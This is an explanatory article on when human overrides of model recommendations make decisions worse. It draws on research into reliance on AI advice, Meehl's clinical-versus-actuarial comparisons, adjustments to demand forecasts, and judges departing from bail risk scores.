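# When human corrections to AI outputs are worse than the outputs they correct

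## What makes an override harmful

Many organizations use a statistical or AI model to propose a decision and let a person make the final one. For instance, a planner sees a sales forecast before ordering stock, and a judge sees a risk score before setting bail. The model's *recommendation* is the decision, forecast or draft it produces before the person acts. In an *override*, the person replaces all or part of that recommendation with a different decision, number or text.

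People are usually allowed to override a model because they may catch its mistakes. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) call this a central promise of keeping a human in the loop. They write that in practice people often cannot tell which recommendations are correct, so people accept some wrong ones and override some right ones. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* describes this problem with the German verb *verschlimmbessern*, which means to make something worse by trying to improve it.

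For a yes/no decision, rejecting a wrong recommendation is a *helpful override*, rejecting a right one is a *harmful override*, and accepting a wrong one is a *missed override*. The table sorts 1,000 invented cases this way.

| | Recommendation was right | Recommendation was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person accepts it | Correct acceptance: 840 | Missed override: 60 |
| Person overrides it | Harmful override: 60 | Helpful override: 40 |

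An override of a forecast is harmful when it is further from the outcome than the original forecast. Suppose a model forecasts sales of 100 units and the shop sells 120. A planner who raised the forecast to 130 would have reduced the error from 20 to 10, but one who raised it to 150 would have increased the error to 30, despite adjusting in the right direction.

When a question has more than two possible answers, a person can also replace one wrong answer with another, which leaves accuracy unchanged. This is common on hard questions. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports results on 122 items where the model had low confidence. With one form of assistance, 61% of participants adopted the AI's suggestion when it was wrong, and those who rejected it reached the right answer only 28.9% of the time.

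Researchers often use other names for the two errors in the table. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls a missed override (accepting wrong advice) "over-reliance" and a harmful override (rejecting right advice) "under-reliance". *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a model's advice without enough checking, produces missed overrides. *Algorithm aversion*, the tendency to discount a model's advice even when it is more accurate than one's own judgment, produces harmful overrides.

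Researchers who record only the AI's recommendations and the final decisions cannot distinguish a reviewer who never noticed an error from one who had the right answer and gave it up. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also records each person's judgment before they see the advice, and counts them as over-relying only if they abandon a correct first judgment for wrong advice.

### The effect on accuracy

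Where the person accepts the recommendation, the result is the same as if nobody had reviewed it. Only the overridden cases can change accuracy, so:

change in accuracy = override rate × (human accuracy on overridden cases − model accuracy on those same cases)

In the table, the model alone is right on 900 of 1,000 cases. The reviewer reverses 100 of its recommendations, of which 60 were right, so the reviewer is right on the other 40. Accuracy changes by 0.10 × (0.40 − 0.60) = −0.02, falling from 90% to 88%.

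The reviewer's overrides lower accuracy by two points. Comparing the reviewer's 40% success rate with the model's overall 90% would put the loss at five points, because the model's overall accuracy mostly reflects cases that the reviewer left alone. The same comparison can make a good reviewer look harmful. Suppose another reviewer reverses 100 recommendations and is right on 70 of them. That 70% looks poor next to 90%, but the model was right on only 30 of those cases, so the overrides raise accuracy from 90% to 94%.

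For yes/no decisions, overrides raise accuracy if the model was wrong on more than half of the cases the person reversed. The override rate alone is a poor guide to whether they do. If a model is right 90% of the time and a reviewer reverses 10% of its decisions, final accuracy can be anywhere from 80% to 100%, depending on which ones the reviewer reverses.

Overrides can be harmful even when people do better with the model than without it. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes an experiment in which people who received algorithmic recommendations predicted more accurately than a control group. They still did significantly worse than the algorithm, so their departures from its recommendations made the predictions less accurate overall.

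*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people judged whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced, with advice from the language model GPT-5.1. Three automotive experts had already determined the right answers, and the researchers chose listings so that the advice was right exactly 75% of the time. Participants overrode the advice in 30.5% of trials. The override was harmful in 20.8% of all trials and helpful in 9.7%, so final accuracy was about 63.9% (75 − 20.8 + 9.7).

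On the overridden cases, the model was right about 68% of the time and the participants about 32%. Random overrides would have landed on a wrong recommendation 25% of the time, so the participants had some ability to tell when the model was wrong. But their 32% was well below the 50% they needed to avoid lowering accuracy. They were laypeople (the researchers excluded car dealers and appraisers), and professionals might have done better.

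Mishra and colleagues also varied how much of the AI's reasoning participants saw. Accuracy rose from 61.8% among those shown the least to 66.9% among those shown the most. Participants shown the most overrode less often, whether the advice was right or wrong, and the researchers found no sign that they had become better at telling right advice from wrong. When a model is right three times out of four, overriding it less often is enough to raise accuracy.

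### Why a better model can make the same reviewer harmful

A more skilled reviewer might catch 80% of the model's errors and mistakenly reverse 5% of its right answers. Over 1,000 cases, a model with 90% accuracy makes 100 errors. The reviewer fixes 80 of them and reverses 45 of the 900 right answers, a net gain of 35 correct answers.

If a new model is right 99% of the time and the reviewer's habits stay the same, the model makes 10 errors per 1,000 decisions and the reviewer fixes 8 of them. But the reviewer also wrongly overrides 5% of the 990 right answers, which is 49 or 50. The organization ends up with 41 or 42 fewer correct decisions per 1,000 than if it had used the model alone, even though the reviewer is as careful and skilled as before.

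To find the break-even point, let *a* be the model's accuracy, *c* the share of errors the reviewer catches and *f* the share of right answers the reviewer reverses. Review changes accuracy by *c*(1 − *a*) − *fa*, which is zero when *a* = *c*/(*c* + *f*). Here *c* is 0.80 and *f* is 0.05, so the break-even accuracy is about 94%.

A reviewer's objection can also be treated as evidence. This reviewer objects to 80% of wrong recommendations and 5% of right ones, so an objection is 16 times as likely when the model is wrong, which is strong evidence of an error. It makes the model more likely wrong than right if the prior odds that the model is right are below 16 to 1, which corresponds to an accuracy below about 94%. At 99% accuracy the odds are 99 to 1, and a reviewer who still caught 80% of errors would have to reverse fewer than about 0.8% of right answers to be worth having.

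Overrides do harm even before anyone notices a loss. The new model is nine points more accurate than the old one, but accuracy after review rises only from 93.5% to about 94.9%. Even with a perfect model it would be only 95%, because the reviewer would still reverse one in 20 right answers.

Real reviewers can have much lower break-even points. The used-car participants overrode about 39% of wrong recommendations and 28% of right ones, so their break-even point was about 58%. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), participants overrode 35.1% of wrong recommendations and 18.4% of right ones, which gives a break-even point of about 66%.

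These calculations hold the reviewer's habits fixed, but they may well change. A better model's remaining errors could be harder to spot, which would make matters worse. People might also come to trust it and reverse fewer right answers, though one experiment on lie detection suggests that trust does not adjust enough. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people working with a weak model reached 57% accuracy, not significantly better than the model alone. People working with a model that was right 90% of the time reached only 76%, even though they had information about the model's accuracy and confidence. This 14-point loss is in the direction the calculations predict, but its size is probably not typical, because people are notoriously bad at detecting lies.

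### Formulas, clinicians and the broken leg

The comparison between people and formulas is older than AI. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether a specialist's informal judgment or a rule built from past outcomes better predicts things like whether a parolee will reoffend. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) restates Meehl's conditions for the comparison, which are that there are few possible outcomes and that the specialist and the rule use the same information.

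The rules could be crude. In the earliest study Meehl found, from 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored Illinois prisoners 0 or 1 on each of 21 factors and added up the points. Burgess's score was right for 86% of the men it marked as unlikely to violate parole, compared with 85% and 80% for two prison psychiatrists. For the men marked as likely violators, the score was right 51% of the time, and the psychiatrists were right 30% and 51% of the time.

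Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl later found the same pattern in a 1989 review in *Science*, as did William Grove and colleagues in a 2000 meta-analysis of 136 comparisons. According to Recht's summary of the meta-analysis, mechanical rules did clearly better than clinicians in 46% of the comparisons and about equally well in 48%, while clinicians did clearly better in fewer than 6%.

Recht argues that this result follows almost by definition once everyone agrees to judge predictions by their average score. For a group of people with identical recorded data, the average score depends only on the prediction they are given and the share of them who go on to have the outcome. If the future resembles the past, the best prediction is therefore a function of the past rate. Suppose 80% of parolees with a certain record succeed. Predicting success for all of them is right 80% of the time. A reviewer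 who has no other information and predicts failure for one in five of them will be right only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

To improve on a sound, up-to-date formula, a person needs *private information*, meaning facts that the model lacks. Meehl's example is a Professor Glotz, who goes to the movies on 90% of Fridays. A table of past Fridays predicts another visit this week. But the professor has just broken a leg, and anyone who knows that will rightly put the chance near zero. A "broken leg" has since become shorthand for a rare, decisive fact that the formula lacks.

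If the formula gives a 90% chance that the professor will go out on Friday, the odds are 9 to 1. A new fact is decisive enough to justify an override only if it is more than nine times as likely on a Friday when the professor stays home as on a Friday when the professor goes out. A broken leg easily meets that standard, but looking tired probably does not. Private information may be true and relevant but still too weak to reverse the prediction, and the more accurate the formula, the stronger the fact has to be.

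Meehl accepted that a clinician might notice things that no table contains, but proposed checking how often the clinician has been right when saying that a case is different. If that record is still worse than the table's, Meehl wrote, "we would be well advised to ignore him." This test is the accuracy formula in words, since it compares the person and the rule only on the cases where the person objects.

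Some people pass at least part of that test. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied staff who used a risk score to help screen calls to a child-maltreatment hotline. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score misestimated the risk, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval. This shows that they could detect errors, though a net gain would also depend on how many correct scores they overrode. Some judges have also outperformed algorithmic recommendations.

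Formulas also become outdated. Recht points out that populations change faster than many prediction rules, and that medical risk assessments may stay the same for decades although they become ineffective within years. A reviewer who has noticed the change can do better than the formula without any special knowledge of the case.

### Different predictions and different goals

Everything so far assumes, as much of the research does, that the person and the model have the same preferences and disagree about the facts. *Decision-aid or Controller?* (2023) notes that work on combining human and machine judgment usually assumes shared preferences, and *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) models the person and the algorithm as having the same penalty for each type of mistake. But a person can agree with every probability the model gives and still override it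 because they have a different goal or tolerance for risk.

Suppose a model puts a patient's chance of a serious disease at 10% and recommends against a further test. If missing the disease is *M* times as bad as testing unnecessarily, the test is worthwhile when the chance of disease is above 1/(1 + *M*). A hospital that sets *M* at 4 will test only above 20% and so won't test this patient, but a doctor who sets *M* at 19 will test above 5% and override the model.

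If the doctor makes that override for 100 such patients and the 10% figure is correct, the doctor orders 90 unnecessary tests and catches 10 cases of disease. Judged by accuracy, 90 of the overrides are harmful and 10 are helpful. By the doctor's weights, the overrides avoid 190 units of harm and cause 90. By the hospital's weights, they avoid 40 and cause 90. The doctor and the hospital agree about the outcomes, so more outcome data can't settle whether the overrides do more harm than good. Someone has to decide how much harm to assign to a missed disease.

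An override can be judged by accuracy alone only when it reflects a different prediction from the AI's. An override that reflects a different goal has to be judged against some goal, and it is not acceptable merely because it reflects a preference. *Decision-aid or Controller?* gives the example of a loan manager whose bias against certain groups conflicts with the lender's aim of making a profit.

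Many overrides reflect both different beliefs and a different weighting of losses. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) treats these as separate quantities, so a decision-maker may differ from the system's designer in one or both. For example, a doctor might think the chance of disease is 15% and also fear a missed diagnosis more than the hospital does. The decision to order the test looks the same whether it comes from the doctor's estimate, the fear of a missed diagnosis, or both. Asking the doctor for a probability as well as a decision would show how much of the disagreement is about the patient's chance of disease.

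## Overrides of demand forecasts

Demand forecasting is one of the easiest places to test whether overrides help, because sales figures arrive whether or not anyone changed the forecast. Companies forecast thousands of products every week or month, so researchers can compare a great many overrides with the software's own predictions. When a shop sells out, though, its sales figures don't show how much more it could have sold.

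*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006) describes how four companies made demand forecasts. Software first produced a *system forecast* for each product from its past sales, using simple methods such as exponential smoothing, which gives recent sales the most weight. Staff from forecasting, marketing, sales and production then met to discuss these forecasts and agree on final ones. They brought promotional plans, weather forecasts and news from customers, much of it private. The software used only past sales, so it couldn't account for upcoming events such as a half-price offer planned for the next month.

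### How to compute forecast value added

*Forecast value added* is the amount by which an adjustment reduces forecast error. Suppose the system forecasts sales of 100 units, a planner raises this to 130, and the shop sells 110. The adjustment doubles the error from 10 to 20, so the forecast value added is −10.

An adjustment in the right direction makes a forecast worse only if it is more than twice as large as the system's error. The system's forecast was 10 units too low, so any increase of less than 20 would have improved it, but the planner added 30.

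Products sell in very different quantities, so companies usually divide each error by actual sales before averaging, which gives the *mean absolute percentage error*. In the example, the percentage error rises from 9.1% to 18.2%, and the forecast value added is about −9 percentage points.

A company can make the same subtraction at every step of its process. *20 Years of FVA* (Gilliland, 2023) describes the purpose as finding steps that fail to improve accuracy or reduce bias, so that the company can drop them. The usual starting point is a *naive forecast*, which repeats the last period's sales. If the software's forecast is no more accurate than that, the company has a problem even before planners adjust it.

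The two forecasts must cover the same products and periods, and the company has to keep every version, including the ones it replaced. *Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for forecasting drug sales, also warns against simple rankings of planners, because those with the worst records may have had the products that were hardest to forecast.

### What happened at four companies

*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) is the best-known study of human adjustments to demand forecasts. It covers more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies. At three of them, adjustments improved accuracy on average. Larger adjustments tended to improve accuracy more, while small ones often reduced it. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones.

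The figures here come from the 2006 version of the study. The three manufacturers (of drugs, food and household products) adjusted between 61% and 92% of their monthly forecasts. The fourth company, a retailer, adjusted 8% of its weekly forecasts in one product group and 14% in another. The table gives the mean absolute percentage error for the forecasts that planners changed, excluding the most extreme values.

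| | Number | Naive forecast | System forecast | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 4,013 | 39.8% | 29.1% | 39.6% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 3,392 | 41.4% | 46.9% | 26.6% |
| Retailer, raised | 3,049 | 27.6% | 32.1% | 64.9% |
| Retailer, lowered | 2,409 | 24.5% | 40.9% | 28.5% |

The manufacturers' 7,405 adjustments produced an average gain of 3.6 points, with a gain of about 20 points on the lowered forecasts and a loss of about 10 on the raised ones. A ban on upward adjustments would have increased the average gain across all 7,405 cases to about 9 points, two and a half times what the manufacturers achieved. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) gives the improvement under such a ban as more than 20 points, but that is the gain on the lowered forecasts alone.

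Percentage errors also exaggerate the contrast between raised and lowered forecasts. A forecast that is too low can be wrong by at most 100% of sales, while one that is too high can be wrong by several hundred percent, so a few large overestimates can dominate the average. The median error fell from 20.2% to 17.6% when the manufacturers raised forecasts and from 20.7% to 15.7% when they lowered them. It seems that many upward adjustments helped a little and a minority of very bad ones outweighed them.

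Some of the bad adjustments were overshoots, but 34% of the manufacturers' upward adjustments were in the wrong direction, compared with 28% of the downward ones. At the retailer the figures were 51% and 21%. Bad timing doesn't seem to fully explain these errors. If a planner expected a promotion to lift sales in May and the lift came in June, the next period's adjustment should usually be right. Yet after a wrong-direction adjustment at the manufacturers, 33% of the next ones were also in the wrong direction, and among upward ones the figure was 43%.

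Larger adjustments were also more likely to go in the right direction. Among the manufacturers' upward adjustments, the larger half went in the right direction 74% of the time and the smaller half only 55%. For downward adjustments, the figures were 79% and 63%. Fildes and Goodwin attribute this to planners making big changes only when they have good information, since senior managers will notice if a big change goes wrong.

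### Why the retailer looked so bad

When the retailer's planners raised a forecast, they doubled the error. Fildes and Goodwin found that these planners were often estimating how much stock the shops would need so that they rarely ran out, rather than the most likely sales. A planner who raises a forecast from 500 to 550 for that reason may agree completely with the system about likely demand.

The retailer's process still had problems. The planners called their numbers "forecasts", so other managers could easily mistake them for predictions. Nobody had decided what risk of running out was acceptable, or checked whether the adjustments led to too much stock.

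The software's forecasts were also poor. When the retailer's planners lowered a forecast, they cut the error from 40.9% to 28.5%, but even then they did worse than the naive forecast, which repeats last week's sales and had an error of 24.5%. Part of their apparent skill came from correcting forecasts that the company could have improved more easily by using the naive one.

Telling planners to keep their forecasts separate from stock policy may not be enough. *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting* (Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov, 2024) reports an experiment with 313 people, most of them experienced forecasters. Participants forecast sales for products with different *service-level targets*, which set how reliably the shop should avoid running out. A high target doesn't affect how much customers want to buy, but it made participants more likely to forecast too much during promotions.

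### Results from six datasets

*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) reanalyzed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies in a common framework. Human adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for just over half of products. Upward adjustments were more likely to make forecasts worse, while downward ones usually helped, especially when they were large.

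In "just over half," a product whose error fell slightly counts the same as one whose error fell a lot, so the figure does not give the net effect. Results also differ widely between companies. Fahimnia and colleagues cite a range of 16.5% to 84.4% for accuracy improvements across the datasets, apparently the share of products that improved. A company at the bottom of that range would do better to leave its system forecasts unadjusted, while one at the top has good reason to let its planners keep adjusting them.

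The reanalysis found only weak evidence that planners made good use of relevant information that the software lacked. Adjustments depended more on what was already on the planner's screen: the current system forecast, the last error and the last adjustment (2023 preprint, quoted in Doherty, 2024, *A Critical Evaluation of the Assumptions of Forecast Value Added*). One adjustment tended to lead to another, mostly in the same direction. None of the datasets recorded why planners made their changes, so the researchers had to infer the reasons from the patterns.

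### Why size and direction predict quality

A planner without news can only add noise. If *g* is the gap between actual sales and the system forecast, and *d* is the planner's adjustment, the remaining gap is *g* − *d*, and so:

change in mean squared error = average of *d*² − 2 × average of (*d* × *g*)

The first term is the error added by moving the forecast at all. The second is the error removed, which is positive only if adjustments tend to move the forecast toward actual demand. Suppose the system has a mean squared error of 400, or a typical miss of 20 units, and a planner adds or subtracts 10 units at random. The second term averages zero, and the mean squared error rises to 500. If the planner adds or subtracts only 2 units, it rises to 404.

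Small adjustments made without new information do little harm to accuracy, and their main drawback is the time they take. The drug company in the 2007 article held 17 review meetings a month, which took about 80 person-hours. A consultant told Fildes and Goodwin that people in such meetings change more of the forecasts they see early on, then accept the rest once they feel they have justified the meeting.

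Planners also react to the last error. People can think of an explanation for almost any movement in a sales graph, including random ones. If last month's sales were high by chance, they are no reason to raise next month's forecast. But recent movements aren't always random. In the 2006 study, adjustments in the same direction as the latest movement in sales brought the largest gains, cutting the median error by 6 points after a rise and 12 after a fall. The simple methods at those companies may have been slow to respond to real changes.

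Optimism explains much of the difference between raising and lowering forecasts. Sales and marketing staff are enthusiastic about their own promotions, and planners listen to them. Jeffrey Baker, in a master's thesis at MIT, also found that staff often enter overrides to match the company's financial goals, which makes forecasts less accurate. A planner who lowers a forecast usually has to resist these pressures, and probably needs a better reason.

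Promotions are the hardest case. They are real information that a system using only past sales lacks, and often the best reason to override it, but they are also where planners are most likely to adjust too much. The solution may be to keep the adjustment but make it smaller. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets found that statistically correcting planners' adjustments for their usual bias improved the forecasts.

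### Does lower error mean more profit?

Companies forecast demand to make money, and accuracy is only a means to that. Doherty correctly argues that forecast value added measures the wrong thing, because a more accurate forecast can leave profit unchanged, or reduce it once the company has paid for the extra work. Doherty's employer, Lokad, has an interest in this argument because it sells software that automates supply chain decisions.

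The planner who raised the forecast from 100 to 130 when sales were 110 doubled the error, but the override could still have saved money. If the shop stocked exactly what the forecast said, and each missed sale cost $5 and each leftover unit $1, the system's forecast would have lost $50 in missed sales and the planner's would have lost $20 in leftovers, a saving of $30.

The journal Foresight printed five replies to Doherty, including one by Jeff Baker, whose thesis appears above. Baker also defended the measure in a 2025 debate that Lokad hosted. He cited a survey of eight consumer-goods companies in which a 1% reduction in forecast error saved about $1.7 million per $1 billion of revenue on things like discounts and excess stock, and about $1 million more on things like lost sales and rush shipping. These averages suggest that accuracy is usually worth something, but they can't show that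 a particular planner's adjustments save more than they cost.

*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, by Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, gives better evidence because it reports an experiment. The experiment covered 24 merchants and more than 17,000 products at a chain of spare-parts shops. It compared full automation with a process in which merchants could override the forecasts that fed the stock-ordering algorithm. The overrides raised profit by 4.92% on average. The study also confirmed that better forecasts do not necessarily raise profits. That finding supports Doherty's complaint about the measure, and the profit gain weakens the case for removing people.

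Doherty also objects that forecast value added can't separate insight from luck. If marketing raises a forecast because of a new slogan and sales go up, nobody knows whether the slogan was responsible. This is a serious problem for a single forecast but a much smaller one for a thousand, because random adjustments increase squared error on average, as the formula above shows, and a planner is unlikely to keep reducing it by luck. But if the system always forecasts too low, anyone who raises every forecast will look skilled, and the company should correct the system instead.

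Departments might also make pointless changes to look useful. Baker suggests asking for the assumptions behind each change and rewarding restraint. The food company Kraft Heinz, for example, tracks how much of its forecasting people leave mostly untouched.

### Planners and machine-learning forecasts

Most of this evidence comes from planners adjusting simple methods. Machine learning has since made forecasts more accurate. The 50 best methods in the M5 forecasting competition, which used Walmart sales data, all relied on it. These models can use prices, promotions and weather, which leaves planners with less private information to add.

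Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl (2022), in *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting*, studied 30 million AI forecasts at a large European retailer, each for one product in one shop on one day in 2019. Planners' adjustments did not improve accuracy on average. Large increases were often wrong, and they were more common than large reductions, which were generally more accurate. This fits the earlier finding that downward adjustments help more than upward ones, but a large upward adjustment was no longer a sign that the planner had good information.

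Planners may also be less patient with AI. McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, ran two laboratory experiments and analyzed about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was replacing a traditional model with an AI one. Poor performance led to larger adjustments when the forecasts came from AI. People at the retailer also adjusted the AI's forecasts more than the older model's. They made smaller adjustments as the algorithm improved, which is what a company would want. However, these results describe only the size of the adjustments, and larger adjustments can make a forecast better or worse.

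People can still improve AI outputs in the right conditions. *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* (Revilla, Saenz and colleagues, 2023) compared levels of human involvement in a retail field experiment. According to *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026), human input in that experiment improved accuracy in stable conditions and over long horizons. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), participants improved on a language model's stock orders. They used specific facts about the product or the market, often stepping in right after a jump in demand and, for a blazer, ordering less than the model in summer and more as autumn approached.

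Forecasts of world events, such as elections and wars, are a harder test because they often lack a long series of past data. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2025) found in *AI-augmented predictions* that language-model assistants made human forecasters more accurate. This finding compares people with and without help, so it doesn't show whether the people improved on what an AI would have predicted alone.

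*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (July 2025) concluded that expert forecasters, as a group, were still clearly more accurate than models such as OpenAI's o3. Models have improved a lot since then, so that result is a poor guide to whether an expert should override a current model. When it is unclear whether the expert or the model is more accurate, averaging their forecasts may be safer than replacing one with the other, unless the expert knows something specific that the model missed.

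### What to assume before there is data

A planning team that hasn't tracked whether its adjustments improve forecasts should assume that they will help for about half of its products, and that it can't yet tell which ones. It should first check that the forecasting system beats a naive forecast. If the system doesn't, fixing it will probably do more good than reviewing its output.

The sensible default is to leave a forecast alone unless someone can name an event missing from the model's data. The team can usually accept a large reduction made for such a reason. It should compare a large increase with the results of similar past promotions, and expect the first guess to be too high. A rule that blocks small changes would do little harm. The company should calculate any extra stock to guard against shortages separately, so that it can weigh the benefit against the cost of unsold stock.

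These defaults are only a starting point, since the six datasets differed so much. To replace them, the team needs to save the system forecast, the adjusted forecast and the reason for each change. Companies tend to overestimate how well they record the reasons. In a survey by Fildes and Goodwin, 69% of respondents claimed to do this, but none of the four companies they observed did so effectively.

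## Overrides of bail recommendations, and how to judge them when outcomes are missing

Harmful overrides are much harder to count in bail than in sales forecasting, where a planner who changes a forecast soon finds out how much the shop sold. When a judge keeps a defendant in jail before trial, the judge never finds out whether that person would have come back to court.

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The judge may release the person on a promise to return, add conditions such as drug treatment, require money bail, or order detention. The decision rests mainly on a prediction of whether the defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again, not on guilt. Researchers call either outcome *pretrial misconduct*.

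Many courts give judges a risk score to help with this prediction. Most scores are simple. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces one that Kentucky adopted in 2011. It added 7 points if the defendant had another case pending, 2 for a prior misdemeanor conviction and 1 for a prior felony conviction. A total of 14 or more out of 24 counted as high risk. Some courts also turn the score into a recommendation to release or detain.

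Judges have plenty of errors to catch in these scores. *Man and machine* cites a 2021 review of six pretrial tools. Given one defendant who went on to commit misconduct and one who did not, the tools would give the first a higher score between 64% and 73% of the time. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

If a judge releases someone against the recommendation, the court later learns whether that person committed misconduct, but if the judge detains someone against the recommendation, nobody learns whether that person would have committed misconduct if released. Researchers call these unseen results *missing outcomes*. They also affect judges, because a judge who wrongly releases someone may end up in the news, while nobody can identify a person whom the judge wrongly detained.

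### Comparing a judge with the algorithm at the same release rate

The most thorough study of bail overrides is *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023). It covers 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The detailed figures here come from the 2023 working paper. The version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025 has the same main findings.

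The city's tool scored each defendant from 1 to 6 on two risks, missing court and being arrested again. It recommended detaining everyone who scored 6 on the risk of a new arrest, about 16% of cases, and releasing everyone else. Judges released 54% of the people it recommended detaining and detained 12% of the people it recommended releasing. Overall, they overrode 18% of its recommendations.

Some judges override simply because they want to release more people than the algorithm recommends, or fewer. To test only whether a judge predicts better than the algorithm, Angelova and colleagues hold the release rate fixed. For a judge who releases 80% of defendants, they ask what would have happened if the court had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. This is a *same-rate comparison*:

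effect of the judge's discretion = misconduct rate among the people the judge released − misconduct rate if the court had released the same number by risk score

A positive result means the judge's choices led to more misconduct than the algorithm's ranking would have. A judge who is stricter or more lenient than the algorithm but ranks defendants the same way gets a result of zero.

Suppose a judge sees 1,000 defendants and releases 800, of whom 128 (16%) commit misconduct. In the table, defendants with a "low score" are the 800 with the lowest risk scores.

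| | Defendants | Committed misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Low score, judge released | 720 | 90 |
| High score, judge released | 80 | 38 |
| Low score, judge detained | 80 | Unknown |
| High score, judge detained | 120 | Unknown |

The judge and the algorithm agree about the 720 and the 120, so those people don't affect the comparison. In effect, the judge released 80 high-score defendants in place of 80 low-score ones. Of the high-score defendants, 38 committed misconduct. The swap was good if more than 38 of the low-score defendants would have done so if released, and bad if fewer would have.

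### Estimating what detained defendants would have done

The most cautious approach is to consider every possible outcome for the 80 low-score detainees. If none of them would have committed misconduct, the algorithm's rate would have been 90 out of 800, or 11.25%, and the judge did 4.75 points worse. If all of them would have, the algorithm's rate would have been 21.25%, and the judge did 5.25 points better. Angelova and colleagues tried this with the real data and found that anywhere from 0% to 98% of the judges could be doing worse than the algorithm, a range too wide to be useful.

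A tempting shortcut is to assume that the low-score people the judge detained were just like the low-score people the judge released. The released ones had a misconduct rate of 12.5% (90 out of 720), so the judge would seem to be 3.5 points worse than the algorithm. But this is unfair to the judge, who may have detained those 80 people because of something worrying that the score left out. The shortcut gives:

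apparent effect = true effect + (misconduct rate if all low-score defendants went free − misconduct rate among the low-score defendants who did go free)

The part in brackets is the *selection bias*. It is zero only if judges' choice of which low-score defendants to detain is unrelated to the defendants' real risk. If judges choose with any skill, the people they detain are riskier than the people they release, and the shortcut makes the judges look worse than they are.

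Angelova and colleagues address this problem by using the other judges' cases. The court runs day and night and judges rotate, so people arrested at the same time and place are assigned to judges almost at random. Each judge therefore sees a similar mix of defendants, but some judges release far more than others. If one judge released every low-score defendant, that judge's cases would show the misconduct rate for the whole group. If no judge is that lenient, researchers can measure how the misconduct rate changes from stricter to more lenient judges and extend the trend to a 100% release rate.

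Suppose one judge releases 80% of low-score defendants, and 12% of those released commit misconduct. The judge in the table releases 90%, with a misconduct rate of 12.5%, and a third judge releases 96%, with a rate of 12.8%. A straight line through these points reaches 13% at full release, which is 104 of the 800 low-score defendants. Since 90 of the defendants released by the judge in the table committed misconduct, about 14 of the 80 that judge detained would have done so if released.

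The judge detained 80 people, 14 of whom would have committed misconduct if released, and released 80 others, 38 of whom did. That made 24 more cases of misconduct than if the judge had followed the algorithm. The judge's misconduct rate was 16% and the algorithm's would have been 13%, so the true effect is 3 points. The shortcut's estimate was half a point higher because of selection bias.

The real analysis repeats this for many score cutoffs to compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. The estimates for individual judges are noisy, especially for judges with few cases, so Angelova and colleagues adjust for chance variation and report the share of judges who do worse than the algorithm rather than rating each judge.

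### How the judges did

At the judges' own release rates, their discretion raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better.

They also compared the judges with a lottery that released the same share of defendants at random. About 69% of the judges did worse than the lottery. This estimate is one of the least certain in the study, with a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 97%. The 90% figure is more precise, with a standard error of 6 points.

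The judges did so badly that releasing everyone would have lowered the misconduct rate among released defendants from 15.9% to an estimated 14.7%. Total misconduct would still have risen, because more people would have been free to commit it. For every 1,000 defendants, the judges released about 830, of whom 132 committed misconduct. Releasing all 1,000 would have kept another 170 people out of jail and led to about 147 cases of misconduct, 15 more than under the judges' decisions.

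These figures imply that only about 9% of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct if released, which is lower than the rate among those who went free. That would be a remarkably poor choice of whom to detain, but an error of one percentage point in the 14.7% figure would change the 9% estimate by about six points.

The differences between judges are probably not just luck. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. If one judge was one point further above the algorithm's misconduct rate than another in the earlier half, the difference between them in the later half was about 0.7 points on average.

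### What the better judges did differently

Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into two groups to study how they differed. The stronger group contains every judge with less than a 90% probability of doing worse than the algorithm, so it probably includes some who don't beat it. As a whole, the stronger group still had 1.5 points less misconduct than the algorithm would have had, while the weaker group had 3.5 points more.

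The stronger and weaker judges overrode at similar rates, at similar risk scores and for defendants with similar records. Angelova and colleagues then trained models to predict each group's decisions from the information that goes into the risk score. If each group had decided as its model predicted, the two groups would have had nearly the same misconduct rates, both slightly worse than the algorithm's. The stronger judges actually did better than their model, and the weaker judges did worse than theirs. Most likely, the stronger judges made good use of private information, while the weaker ones would have done better without it.

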